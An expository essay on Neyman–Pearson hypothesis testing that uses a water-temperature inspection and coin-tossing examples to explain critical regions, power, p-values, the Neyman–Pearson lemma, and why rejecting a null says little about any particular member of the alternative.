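# What Rejecting a Null Hypothesis Does and Does Not Show About the Alternatives

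## How a Neyman–Pearson test is set up

A statistical hypothesis test is a procedure for using data to decide whether to reject a claim about the process that produced the data. The claim under test is the null hypothesis (H0), often a claim of no effect or no difference. The alternative hypothesis (H1) consists of everything else the statistician treats as possible. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave this kind of test its standard mathematical form in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), and researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and physics still use versions of it.

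A rejection counts against the null, but it is harder to say what the rejection implies about the alternative. The alternative usually contains many hypotheses, and data that fit the null badly may fit most of them even worse. A few definitions, one theorem and one numerical example will show how this can happen.

### One hundred temperature readings

This example comes from *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025), by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. After an accident at a water plant, engineers have repaired the cooling system, which is supposed to keep the mean temperature of the discharged water from rising above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Inspectors take 100 readings at random times. Individual readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true mean, with a known standard deviation of 10 degrees. The standard deviation of the average of 100 readings,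 called the standard error, is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1 degree. So if the true mean is 150, the average will be within 2 degrees of 150 about 95% of the time.

The inspectors decide beforehand to reject the null hypothesis of 150 if their readings average 152 or more. The readings then average 152.

The statistical model is the full set of probability distributions that the test allows for. Here, each distribution describes 100 independent readings, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, with one distribution for each true mean from 150 upward. The null hypothesis contains only the distribution with a mean of exactly 150. The alternative contains all the others, including those with means of 150.3, 152 and 170. The normal shape, the independence of the readings and the standard deviation are the same throughout the model, so this test does not check them.

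Neyman and Pearson distinguished simple hypotheses from composite ones. A simple hypothesis fixes the probability of every possible result, and a composite hypothesis is a set of simple ones. In this example, "the mean is 150" is simple because the model already specifies a normal curve with a known standard deviation. If the standard deviation were unknown, the hypothesis would be composite, because it would include every normal curve centred on 150. The alternative, "the mean is above 150", is composite in either case.

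A null can also be composite. Mayo's is "the mean is 150 or less", the natural claim for a safety limit. This changes neither the cut-off nor the arithmetic below, because an average of 152 is more probable if the mean is 150 than if it is lower. Keeping the null to the single value makes the theory easier to follow.

### The critical region and the two errors

A test in Neyman and Pearson's sense is a rule that lists, before anyone sees the data, the results for which one will reject the null. Those results form the critical region. Strictly speaking this region lies in a space of 100 dimensions, one for each reading, but the inspectors' rule depends only on the average, so one can picture it as the stretch of the number line from 152 upward. (Neyman and Pearson offered such rules as guides to behaviour over many uses, which gives "reject" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary speech.)

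Any such rule can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting the null when it is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject it when some member of the alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson compared the two errors to those in Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Mathematics cannot settle whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one, because that depends on the punishment and on the danger to the public. They therefore left the investigator to decide how to balance the two errors.

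The significance level, alpha, is the highest probability of rejecting the null when it is true. If the true mean is 150, an average of 152 lies two standard errors above it. Alpha here is therefore about 0.023, the area under a normal curve beyond two standard errors on one side. Mayo rounds it to 0.025, for which the exact cut-off would be 151.96.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null if a given member of the alternative is true. It has to be worked out member by member:

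| True mean | Probability that the average reaches 152 |
|---|---|
| 150 (the null) | 0.023 |
| 151 | 0.16 |
| 152 | 0.50 |
| 153 | 0.84 |
| 154 | 0.98 |

If the true mean is 152, the average is as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it, so the power is 0.50. If the true mean is 153, the cut-off is one standard error below the mean, so 84% of averages will exceed the cut-off and the other 16% will produce Type II errors. Saying that a test "had 84% power" is therefore incomplete without specifying which value of the mean under the alternative is meant.

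With a fixed number of readings, the inspectors can make one kind of error less likely only by making the other more likely. Raising the cut-off to 153 would reduce alpha to about 0.001, but it would also reduce the power against a true mean of 153 from 0.84 to 0.50. Taking more readings eases this trade-off. With 400 readings the standard error would be half a degree, so a cut-off of 151 would keep alpha at 0.023 and raise the power against a true mean of 152 from 0.50 to 0.98.

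### The p-value

Alpha and power are both known before anyone measures the water's temperature. The p-value can be calculated only afterward, because it is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For an observed average of 152, it is the probability of an average of 152 or more when the true mean is 150, which is 0.023.

This equals alpha only because the observed average is exactly at the cut-off. If the average had been 153, the p-value would have been about 0.001. If it had been 151, the p-value would have been 0.16, and the inspectors would not have rejected the null hypothesis. Alpha would have been 0.023 in both cases. Mayo (2020), in *Statistical Tests and Scientific Inference*, a chapter of her 2018 book, points out that the test can be run using the p-value, since rejecting when the p-value is at most alpha gives the same verdicts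 as rejecting when the average is at least 152. Using the p-value is optional, though, and *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) describes the classical Neyman–Pearson procedure as neither requiring nor providing one.

People often confuse the p-value with alpha, both in print and in lectures. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, gives the correct formula for the p-value but then describes it as "the probability of erroneous rejection". If the average had been 153, the p-value of 0.001 would be the false rejection rate of a rule with its cut-off at 153, which is not the rule the inspectors adopted. Their rule rejects a true null 2.3% of the time, whatever average they observe. *To P or not to P* (2013) makes the general point that alpha is set before the data exist and so cannot depend on them.

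A worse mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data. It cannot be that probability, because it is calculated by assuming that the null is true. Finding the probability of the hypothesis itself requires something more, which Bayes' theorem supplies below.

### Why the test rejects where it does

Alpha alone does not explain why the critical region should be the high averages, since many other regions have the same alpha. The inspectors could reject 150 whenever the average is 148 or less, which also happens 2.3% of the time under the null. Or they could reject it whenever the average falls in an interval about 0.057 degrees wide centred on 150, which has the same probability. These rules produce false rejections no more often than the sensible one, but they rarely detect water hotter than 150 degrees. If the true mean is 153, the interval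 rule rejects about once in 4,000 tries and the rule based on low averages almost never does.

Both rules reject the null more often when it is true than when the mean is 153. In 1931, while they were still developing their theory, Neyman wrote to Pearson about a test he had found with this defect. Mayo reports that Neyman's wife, Lola, replied "good boys!" when he told her that he and Pearson had invented a test that rejects the true hypothesis more often than some false ones.

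What separates good regions from bad ones is how they do under the alternative, and the tool for comparing them is the likelihood ratio: the probability (or, for continuous measurements, the density) of the observed data under one simple hypothesis, divided by that under another. In the water example the ratio for a mean of *m* against a mean of 150 works out as

exp[(*m* − 150) × (average − midpoint of *m* and 150)].

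With an average of 152, the ratio for 152 against 150 is e², about 7.4, and the ratio for 153 against 150 is e^1.5, about 4.5. Some statisticians read such ratios as measures of evidence, but in Neyman and Pearson's theorem the ratios determine which results go in the critical region.

The theorem, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, concerns a simple null and a simple alternative. Among all tests with a given alpha, the most powerful one rejects when the likelihood ratio of the alternative to the null exceeds a cut-off. Nikulin notes in the encyclopedia entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* that people often call it the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics.

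An example with only three possible outcomes shows why it should be true. Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, uses these probabilities:

| | Outcome a | Outcome b | Outcome c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the null | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Under the alternative | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Adding an outcome to the critical region raises the probability of rejecting a true null by the outcome's probability under the null, and raises the power by its probability under the alternative. Alpha limits the first total, so the best test starts with the outcomes that add the most power per unit of alpha. Outcome c adds the most, at 2.5 units, and outcome a adds the least. With an alpha of 0.2, the best test rejects only on c and has a power of 0.5. With an alpha of 0.35, rejecting on c leaves 0.15, which is half of b's probability under the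 null. The best test therefore always rejects on c and rejects on b at the toss of a fair coin, for a power of 0.5 plus 0.15, or 0.65. The coin is needed only because the outcomes are discrete. With a continuous measurement such as an average temperature, one can place the cut-off to use all of alpha exactly.

The general proof, which follows the one from 1933, needs little more than this. Let P0 and P1 be probabilities under the null and the alternative. Let R be the region where the likelihood ratio is at least *c*, with *c* chosen so that P0(R) equals alpha. Let S be any other region with P0(S) also equal to alpha.

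1. R and S may overlap. Set the overlap aside, and call what is left "R only" and "S only". Since R and S had equal probability under the null and both have lost the same piece, P0(R only) = P0(S only).
2. Everywhere in R the data are at least *c* times as probable under the alternative as under the null. So P1(R only) is at least *c* × P0(R only).
3. Everywhere outside R they are less than *c* times as probable. So P1(S only) is at most *c* × P0(S only).
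4. By step 1 the two right-hand sides are equal, so P1(R only) is at least P1(S only). Put the overlap back on both sides, and P1(R) is at least P1(S).

The power of a test is the probability P1 of its critical region under the alternative, so no rival region S with the same alpha has more power than R. This also holds if S has a smaller alpha than R, because S then contains even less probability under the null hypothesis.

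For the water plant, the formula above shows that the likelihood ratio of any mean above 150 against 150 rises with the average. The region where the ratio passes a cut-off is therefore also a region where the average passes a cut-off. Neyman and Pearson used this case as their first illustration, and they found something beyond the lemma, that with alpha fixed, the same region is best against every member of the alternative. The cut-off on the ratio is 7.4 for a mean of 152 and 4.5 for a mean of 153, but both correspond to an average of 152. Statisticians call such a test uniformly most powerful. It exists here because every mean in the alternative is above 150. If the model also allowed means below 150, the best region against those would be the low averages, and no single region would be best against every alternative.

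The inspectors therefore don't need to guess how hot the water might be before designing their test, and "reject" is the same event whether they were worried about 151 or 170. The lemma also doesn't require the cut-off on the ratio to be above 1. For 156 against 150 the cut-off is e⁻⁶, about 0.0025, so the most powerful test of 150 against 156 at this alpha will reject 150 on an average that is about 400 times more probable under 150 than under 156.

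That oddity comes from fixing alpha and then maximising power, but one could weigh the errors differently. If the alternative is a mean of 153, a cut-off of 151.5, halfway between the two hypotheses, makes both errors equally likely, at about 0.067 each. Their sum is 0.13, compared with 0.18 for the cut-off of 152, and no other rule has a smaller sum. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (Saint-Mont, 2018) discusses the halfway rule and quotes Cornfield's 1966 complaint that so large a theory rests on "so frail a distinction and so delicate a preference". The complaint has some force when the two hypotheses stand on an equal footing, but when a false alarm would shut down a water plant, there is a clear reason to cap false alarms specifically.

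### Bayes' theorem in odds form

None of the quantities above is the probability that a hypothesis is true. Calculating that requires a prior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis before the data. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior probability, the one after the data. For two simple hypotheses, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Suppose the only possible means were 150 and 152, and the inspectors initially thought them equally probable. The prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 7.4, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 1 in favour of 152. The null's posterior probability is then about 0.12, five times the p-value of 0.023.

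### Fisher's test and the textbook mixture

Researchers who report a "significant" result today have usually not followed all of Neyman and Pearson's procedure. The statistician R. A. Fisher developed an older one in the 1920s. Perezgonzalez (2016), in *Fisher, Neyman-Pearson or NHST?*, sets out both step by step for teachers. In Fisher's significance test, the researcher chooses a suitable statistic, states a null hypothesis, calculates the p-value and uses it to judge how strong the evidence is against the null. The researcher does not state an alternative or calculate power, and need not fix a significance level beforehand. A small p-value means that either something rare has happened or the null is false.

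If the inspectors' average had been 151.9, the p-value would have been 0.029, and Fisher would have seen practically the same evidence as at 152. Under the Neyman–Pearson rule, the inspectors reject the null hypothesis at 152 but not at 151.9, because the rule's error rates hold only if they follow it.

Fisher's test doesn't state an alternative, but somebody has to decide that high averages are the "extreme" ones, and that decision already points towards means above 150. Mayo quotes a remark from her work with the statistician David Cox that in Fisher's test the alternatives "lurk in the undergrowth". Pearson wanted them stated explicitly. In a 1938 passage that Saint-Mont quotes, he said the only good reason to reject a hypothesis is that a rival accounts for the observations "with a greater degree of probability". Once the alternative is named, the lemma gives a reason for choosing one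 critical region over another. Fisher relied on judgement for that choice, which in an example this simple leads to the same region.

Textbooks merged the two procedures. Perezgonzalez traces the mixture, known as null hypothesis significance testing, to Lindquist's work in 1940. Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, attributes its spread to the growth of American universities after the Second World War, when the GI Bill brought more than two million veterans to campus and trained statisticians were scarce. A procedure that worked the same way in every department and required little judgement about the particular case suited those conditions well.

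*Null hypothesis significance tests* (Schneider, 2014) describes a procedure in which the researcher sets up a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect, without specifying what the research hypothesis predicts, and adopts a 5% significance level. If p falls below 0.05, the researcher declares the result significant and accepts the research hypothesis. The p-value comes from Fisher and the name alpha from Neyman and Pearson, but most textbooks present both, along with power, as parts of a single theory.

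That last step is not part of either Fisher's test or Neyman and Pearson's. Fisher's test has no stated alternative to accept. Neyman and Pearson's has one, but in the water example it is the whole range of means above 150, and the rule does not provide for accepting 153 in particular.

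## Writing out everything the alternative contains

After a rejection, it helps to write out what "not the null" covers. At the water plant, it covers 150.1, 151, 170 and every other mean above 150. Logicians call this a disjunction (H1a or H1b or H1c, and so on). It is true if even one of its members is true, so the inspectors claim very little by asserting it. "The mean is above 150" would be true whether the water was a tenth of a degree too warm or 20 degrees too hot.

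Evidence for a disjunction need not be evidence for each member. Suppose the only suspects in a burglary are a butler, a cook and a gardener, and the police find a footprint that fits the gardener's boots but is far too big for the other two. The footprint counts against the butler, so it supports "the cook or the gardener did it", even though it also counts against the cook. Similarly, the average of 152 at the water plant led the inspectors to reject a mean of 150, but it also counts against a mean of 156, because it fits 156 far worse than it fits 150.

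The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) calls null hypothesis significance testing a "parody of falsificationism", in which researchers reject a straw-man null A and take this as evidence for their preferred alternative B. But B is one of many alternatives on the written-out list, and rejecting A does not single it out.

### Five heads in five tosses

The same result can bear differently on different members of the alternative. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) gives the example of someone who tosses a coin five times and gets five heads. If the tosses are fair, the probability of this is (1/2)^5, or 1/32. No result has more heads, so 1/32, or about 0.031, is also the one-sided p-value (the p-value that counts only results in one direction as extreme). One therefore rejects the hypothesis of fair tosses at the 5% level.

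Aust and colleagues then consider two explanations. The first is that the coin has heads on both sides, which would make five heads certain. The data favour this explanation over fair tossing by 32 to 1. The second is that the tosser always started with heads facing up, which makes heads come up about 51.5% of the time, according to the experimental estimate they use. They calculate that the data favour this explanation over fair tossing by only 1.17 to 1, which is almost no evidence for it. The tosses are unfair under both explanations, and the p-value is 0.031 whichever one is considered.

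The table gives the likelihood ratios of four of the list's other entries to a fair toss. It covers five heads and the result that Aust and colleagues consider next, in which the fifth toss comes up tails.

| Member of "not a fair toss" | Five heads | Four heads, then a tail |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin | 32 | 0 |
| Heads 80% of the time | 10 | 2.6 |
| Heads about 51.5% of the time | 1.17 | 1.09 |
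| Heads 25% of the time | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Five heads count against the coin in the bottom row as strongly as they count for the two-headed coin. A one-sided test would normally put tails-heavy coins in the null, but anyone who then concludes that "the coin isn't fair" has put them back in the alternative.

In the right-hand column, a single tail has taken the two-headed coin from the best explanation in the table to an impossible one, while the 80% coin still does better than a fair one. The p-value has gone from 0.031 to 0.19. It could not have registered what happened to the two-headed coin, because nobody used that hypothesis in calculating it. (That 32 is the reciprocal of the p-value for five heads is, as Aust and colleagues point out, a coincidence of this example.)

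### Two studies that reject the same null

Suppose two laboratories each toss the same coin 100 times. One gets 60 heads and the other gets 90. Both use a one-sided test of fairness at the 5% level. The p-values are 0.028 and about 10⁻¹⁷, so both laboratories reject fairness, and a reviewer could truthfully write that both studies found the coin biased towards heads.

The two results imply very different biases. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would give 90 or more heads in about two of every 100 billion runs of 100 tosses, and a 90% coin would give 60 or fewer in about three of every quadrillion. The best compromise is 75%, since the two laboratories got 150 heads in 200 tosses, but even a 75% coin would give 60 or fewer heads only 0.07% of the time and 90 or more only 0.014% of the time. No single bias fits both results, so something differed between the laboratories, and a reader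 told only that "both rejected the null" would miss this.

The laboratory with 60 heads has evidence *for* fairness if the alternative is a bias that the other laboratory's result suggests. Sixty heads are about 30 times more probable with a fair coin than with one that lands heads 75% of the time, and over 4 trillion times more probable than with one that lands heads 90% of the time.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes counting such results as support for the same theory in *Likelihood functions, p-values, and the replication crisis*, a dialogue between a working scientist and a Bayesian. The Bayesian argues that different effect sizes are different hypotheses because they give the observations different probabilities. If one experiment finds a significant effect of 0.4 and another finds a significant effect of 0.1, the Bayesian says that "the experiment has not replicated".

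Those two numbers alone don't support that conclusion. If the standard errors were 0.15 and 0.04, both effects would be significant, but the gap between them would be less than two standard errors, and a single effect of about 0.12 would fit both fairly well. An FAQ on the same proposal, *likelihoods not pvalues*, gives a better example. Three studies of a coin report 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the values that a 5% test would not reject) of 0.7 to 0.9, 0.53 to 0.62, and 0.503 to 0.511. All three exclude 0.5, and none overlaps another. The FAQ connects this pattern with the "decline effect", in which replications of a striking first result find smaller and smaller effects.

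Yudkowsky's remedy is for researchers to report likelihoods instead of p-values. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about this under a post called *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr... oops*, whose author had set out to refute a different example of Yudkowsky's and ended up agreeing with it. One commenter raised three objections:

- **Selective reporting.** Someone who tosses ten coins and shows only the heads will mislead readers whichever statistic they use, and studies with null results often never appear at all. Another commenter answered that a scientific paper implicitly promises full disclosure, so leaving results out is lying. The objector replied that, by that definition, nobody could manipulate p-values without lying either.
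- **Picking the alternative afterwards.** A researcher who may choose the rival bias after seeing the tosses can turn a very low p-value into an impressive likelihood ratio. The two-headed coin illustrates this, because no other bias makes five heads more probable, and so 32 to 1 is the most that any choice of bias could give. The reply was that a Bayesian would give a bias chosen in this way a low prior probability.
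- **Testing both hypotheses.** Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin and checking the p-value will eventually reject fairness at the 5% level. But if they also test a bias of 55%, the same tosses may reject that far more decisively. On this view the gain comes from naming a second hypothesis, and p-values can deliver it too.

The last objection seems right about the two laboratories. An ordinary significance test of whether their coins had the same bias finds a gap of 4.9 standard errors, with a p-value of about one in a million. One check that Yudkowsky suggests would miss the problem. It is to see whether the best hypothesis gives the combined data a much lower likelihood than one would expect if that hypothesis were true. A 75% coin should give about 150 heads in 200 tosses, and there were exactly 150, so the combined likelihood looks normal. The FAQ's other suggestion, to see whether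 the likelihoods from different studies peak in different places, does catch the problem. Yudkowsky is right about the tally, because two rejections of a null may favour incompatible members of the alternative.

### The critical region depends on the member in view

The list of alternatives also matters before the data come in, because it affects the choice of critical region. In their 1933 paper, Neyman and Pearson drew a diagram of a null with two alternatives, A and B. Each possible result is a point on the page. Spots show where results tend to fall under the null, small circles under A, and crosses under B. Neyman and Pearson marked four possible critical regions with equal numbers of spots inside, so that each would reject a true null equally often. The best region against A is everything to the right of a certain line, because it contains the most circles. The best region against B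 may be a disc centred on the crosses. A result in only one of these two regions rejects the null in one test but not in the other, although the null and alpha are the same.

Suppose a coin is tossed five times. Under the null, the tosses are fair and independent, so all 32 possible sequences are equally probable. Under alternative A, the coin lands heads 80% of the time. Under alternative B, the coin has no overall preference, but someone tosses it so regularly that each toss repeats the previous result 80% of the time. With an alpha of 2/32, the critical region can contain two sequences. The best choice against A is the all-heads sequence and any one sequence with a single tail. The best choice against B is the all-heads sequence and the all-tails sequence. The table gives the probability that each region leads to a rejection.

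| Reject on | Null true | A true (biased coin) | B true (repeating tosses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads, or four heads then a tail | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Five heads, or five tails | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Someone who gets five tails rejects the null if their alternative was that tosses repeat, and keeps it if their alternative was a heads-heavy coin. Someone who gets five heads rejects the null under either alternative, and cannot tell from the rejection which explanation is better.

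Even the rule of rejecting 150 when the average is almost exactly 150, which is useless for detecting hot water, would make good sense if the inspectors suspected that somebody had invented the readings. *The Implied 2nd Hypothesis in NHST*, a teaching page, uses a similar rejection region, containing samples too *similar* to what the null predicts, to argue that every rejection relies on an implied second hypothesis.

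Sixty heads in 100 tosses give a one-sided p-value of 0.028, so at the 5% level one may conclude that the coin lands heads more than half the time. A two-sided test, which also counts an excess of tails as extreme, gives a p-value of 0.057, so one may not conclude that the probability of heads differs from one half. *The One-Sided P-Value Paradox* (Etz) discusses this kind of case, in which the data are enough for the narrower claim but not for the broader one that follows from it. The two results are compatible because alpha limits how often a rule makes false rejections. The two-sided rule must reserve half of that limit for results with too many tails, so it requires more heads to reject. But one cannot treat the results as grades of support for the two claims, because a disjunction ("more or less than half") can never be less probable than one of its members ("more than half").

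### Whether "not the null" is a hypothesis at all

Perezgonzalez objects that negating the null is not enough to produce a valid alternative. "The difference is not zero" doesn't specify the size of the difference, so a researcher cannot use it to calculate a test's power or the number of readings to take. He proposes choosing a minimum effect size, the smallest difference that would matter, and writing it into both hypotheses. If the discharged water did harm only at 153 degrees or above, the alternative would become "at least 153" and the null would also include smaller excesses.

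This is good advice for planning a study, and it removes the least interesting members from the list. The new alternative is still a disjunction that includes both 153 and 170, though. It also requires a different test, because if the null includes every mean below 153, the inspectors must raise their cut-off from 152 to 155 to keep alpha at 0.023. An average of 152, which was enough to reject 150, would not come close to establishing the new alternative.

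Fisher also said in 1935 that the opposite of a null hypothesis could not itself serve as a null because it is "inexact" (quoted in Cousineau, 2025, *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*). The opposite specifies no single value, so it does not determine the probability of any result.

Cousineau, a psychologist, goes further and argues that an ordinary significance test has no alternative hypothesis, because researchers calculate the cut-offs from the null, alpha and the sample size. On his account, a researcher who rejects the null goes from not knowing to ruling out the null, and failing to reject it changes nothing.

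This is about right as a description of how little a rejection establishes. But Cousineau's own derivation of the t test, the standard test for a difference between two groups' means, does use an alternative. He compares a model in which the groups share one mean with a more general model in which the means may differ. The general model serves as an alternative, though he doesn't call it one, and a large gap between the groups counts as extreme because of the comparison with it.

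Cousineau recommends that researchers who do want an alternative should name a single value for it. They could then set both error rates, and rejecting the null would mean that the evidence favours the named value. Singh, Singh and Smarandache (2008), in *A Note On Testing Of Hypothesis*, show that the conclusion can depend on which value is the null. Suppose the inspectors test 150 against 156, and then 156 against 150 with the same alpha. They reject 150 if the average is 152 or more, and they reject 156 if it is 154 or less, so with an average of 153 they reject both. If the named value is 152 instead, they reject it only when the average is 150 or less, so with an average of 151 they reject neither.

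The two tests always agree only if the named value is exactly twice as far from the null as the cut-off is. At the water plant, that value is 154. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend testing 150 against everything above it, which makes the alternative a disjunction again, so a rejection means "above 150" and no particular value. Naming a single value such as 156 is more definite, but the true value may be neither 150 nor 156. Assuming that it is 150 or higher is safe, at least within the model, but vague.

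### Everything else in the model, and everything else in the world

The inspectors' model assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation, as Neyman and Pearson did in their first example. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the truth is outside the model.

"Not the null" can therefore mean everything else inside the model, which at the water plant is "the mean is above 150". It can also mean everything else in the world, which adds readings that depend on one another, a thermometer that is off, and a clerk who copied the figures wrongly. Watson describes this wider meaning in a 1983 textbook passage, which Etz (2014) reproduces in *Are all significance tests*. If the p-value is small, Watson writes, then "a rare event has happened, or the assumed distribution is wrong". The assumed distribution consists of the value 150 and all the other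 assumptions used to calculate the p-value, and any of them could be wrong.

Even a weak correlation between readings can make a high average much more likely when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the inspectors take all 100 readings with one thermometer, and each thermometer of this make is off by a fixed amount that varies between instruments with a standard deviation of 1.73 degrees. All the readings share this error, so any two of them have a correlation of 0.03, which is far too small to notice in a plot. But the shared error doesn't average out, so the true standard error is about 2 degrees instead of 1. When the water is at exactly 150 degrees, an average of 152 or more therefore turns up 16% of the time instead of 2.3%.

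More readings from the same thermometer would raise the false alarm rate. With 400 readings, the inspectors would think their standard error was half a degree and would lower the cut-off to 151. Their false alarm rate would be 29%.

The repeating coin tosses are a similar case. Five heads in a row are 6.6 times as probable with those tosses as with fair, independent ones, even though the coin lands heads half the time in the long run. A statistician whose model contains only independent tosses would correctly reject the hypothesis that the tosses are fair and independent, but would wrongly conclude that the coin favours heads.

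Gelman (2015), in *What hypothesis testing is all about*, mentions a test he once applied to an election where people suspected fraud. Rejecting the null, he writes, "would not imply fraud, not at all", since fraud is only one of the things that could disturb the pattern he was testing. The test was still useful because he did not reject the null, so that particular pattern gave no evidence of fraud.

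Fisher thought this was a reason to distrust lists of alternatives. In *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, the statistician Stephen Senn (2015) quotes a letter in which Fisher complains that Neyman and Pearson's method gives definite results only with the help of "hidden postulates", which one could justifiably believe only after extensive experience. Senn takes these postulates to be the alternative hypotheses. Fisher had a point, since writing down a model means claiming to know a good deal already. But his own tests also needed assumptions such as independence, and a written list at least lets a reader see what is missing from it.

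The catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list", doesn't assign a probability to any particular data, so one cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for it. *likelihoods not pvalues* proposes a method, called strict confusion, for testing a hypothesis without listing any alternatives. One compares the likelihood that the hypothesis gives the data with the likelihood one would typically see if the hypothesis were true. In the paper's example, a coin that supposedly lands heads 90% of the time gives 15 tails in 20 tosses. The probability of that sequence is more than a trillion times lower than is typical for such a coin, which casts serious doubt on the 90% hypothesis whether or not anyone has a better one.

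The method fails for a fair coin, which gives every sequence of a given length the same probability. Five heads in a row, or 500, are exactly as probable as a typical sequence of the same length. To find 500 heads suspicious, one needs at least a vague idea of a coin that would produce them.

Mayo (2013), in *Why I am not a "dualist" in the sense of Sander Greenland*, prefers to ask one question at a time: whether there is any effect, how large it is, whether the readings are independent, and what might have caused the effect. She contrasts this with the standard Bayesian approach, which she describes as needing a complete set of hypotheses at the outset, with a prior probability for each or for a catch-all. Working piecemeal means the inspectors don't have to imagine every possible fault before they begin, but they still have to think of the thermometer at some point, because no analysis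 of the 100 readings would reveal an error that shifts them all equally. To detect such an error, they would have to put a second thermometer in the water.

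## What the verdict "reject" promises

Stars that look close together from the earth may belong to one system, or they may be far apart and only happen to line up. Neyman and Pearson began their 1933 paper with this old problem and the usual approach to it, which is to calculate how probable so close a grouping would be by chance. If the probability is very small, one concludes that chance is probably not the explanation. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand thought that no test of this kind could give reliable results, but Émile Borel thought that one could if it used a feature of the stars that was in some way remarkable.

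Where the question was whether one particular group of stars forms a system, Neyman and Pearson sided with Bertrand. They doubted that the improbability of a grouping under chance, however extreme, was in itself evidence of another cause. The angle between two stars can take any value on a continuous scale, so each exact value has a probability of zero, and every arrangement of stars is improbable in this sense. They were inclined to think that no test based on probability theory "can by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. (They made an exception for certainties, since drawing a black ball from a bag settles whether the bag contained one.)

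Neyman and Pearson agreed with Borel that efficient tests were possible if one asked for a rule of behaviour that would seldom be wrong in the long run. The inspectors' rule, which has a false alarm rate of 2.3%, is an example. Neyman and Pearson added that following such a rule gives no information about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

### Choosing which improbability counts

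Neyman (1952), in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*, described the traditional reasoning as a disbelief in miracles. We don't believe the hypothesis because, if it were true, the data would be a miracle. He then proved that whether the data are a miracle depends on how one looks at them.

Student's test, the standard test of whether a normal distribution has a mean of zero, uses the average of the readings divided by their standard deviation. Neyman constructed a rival statistic based on the difference between the first two readings. If the true mean is zero, the two statistics have the same distribution, so they are equally likely to be extreme. But their product never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so readings that give a very large, improbable value of one statistic give a small, ordinary value of the other.

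Anyone who always used whichever statistic looked worse for the hypothesis would reject it whatever the data were. Neyman showed that for any set of readings that are not all zero, one can construct a statistic that has the same distribution as Student's but is infinite for those readings. To prefer Student's statistic, one has to consider the alternatives. If the mean were not zero, one would expect a large average, but not a large gap between the first two readings.

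### A geneticist's doubts

Neyman illustrated the long-run promise with an imaginary geneticist who suspects that organisms with two copies of a certain recessive gene do not reproduce. The established view is that they reproduce like the others. The geneticist has only old counts of how many organisms had two copies among 8 in the second generation of one experiment and among 10 in the third generation of another. If the established view is right, about a quarter of each generation should have two copies. If the geneticist is right, the proportion should be one ninth in the second generation and one sixteenth in the third, so low counts favour the suspicion.

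The geneticist adopts a critical region of four results: none in either experiment, one in the first only, one in the second only, and two in the first only. This region has an alpha of 0.058 and a power of 0.633. The observed counts are two and zero, which is in the region, so the geneticist should voice the doubts at the next meeting.

Neyman then warned that this analysis "does not contribute anything about the falsehood or correctness" of the established view. The geneticist can be certain only that someone who always uses this method will rarely raise unjustified doubts, and will detect false hypotheses at least as often as any other method with the same alpha would.

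This seems too strong. By Neyman's own figures, counts of two and zero have a probability of 0.089 if the geneticist is right and 0.018 if the established view is right. A result that is about five times as probable under one hypothesis as under another surely has some bearing on which is true. Neyman's reason was that no test can give "definite information" when the same results are possible under both hypotheses. That is correct if "definite" means conclusive, but inconclusive evidence can still be worth having.

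### Accepting a hypothesis as an action

Neyman called his view inductive behaviour, in contrast to inductive reasoning. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957), he divided the last phase of a scientific study into three steps. The scientist imagines several hypotheses, deduces what each implies about the data, and decides what to do. He considered only the second step to be reasoning, which is deductive, and called the third "an act of will".

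Neyman took his example from Fisher, who had tested whether four kinds of mice appeared in the same proportions in four series of crosses. The p-value was below 0.01, and Fisher wrote that the departures from equal proportions were therefore "not fortuitous". Neyman objected that this doesn't follow, because p-values below 0.01 turn up about 1% of the time when the proportions are equal. He thought Fisher had taken a calculated risk by deciding to act from then on as if the kinds of mice differed in their chances of survival, and that there would be "some unpleasantness" if they did not.

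People can also act against their beliefs. Whenever Neyman took a pleasure trip by aeroplane, he was firmly convinced that it would not crash, but he bought accident insurance anyway. In a 1950 textbook, he applied the same distinction to tests, writing that to accept a hypothesis means only to take one action rather than another and does not imply believing it. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) still described the statistician's task as deducing rules for adjusting actions to observations. He treated what counted as success as a subjective matter outside mathematics.

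In the formal theory, the inspectors may "accept H1" after rejecting the null hypothesis of 150 degrees. Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson, in *Evidence in Classical Statistics*, describe a Neyman–Pearson test as one in which rejecting the null goes together with accepting the alternative. This works because the theory assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, so the inspectors can take whatever action they had planned for water above 150 degrees, such as shutting the plant.

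Accepting H1 in this sense is a decision the inspectors can make without believing H1 and without accepting 152 or any other member of it. "Accept" has an even looser meaning for results outside the critical region. The 1933 paper allowed a tester to accept the null or to remain in doubt, and Neyman's 1952 lectures used "accept" as shorthand for "not reject".

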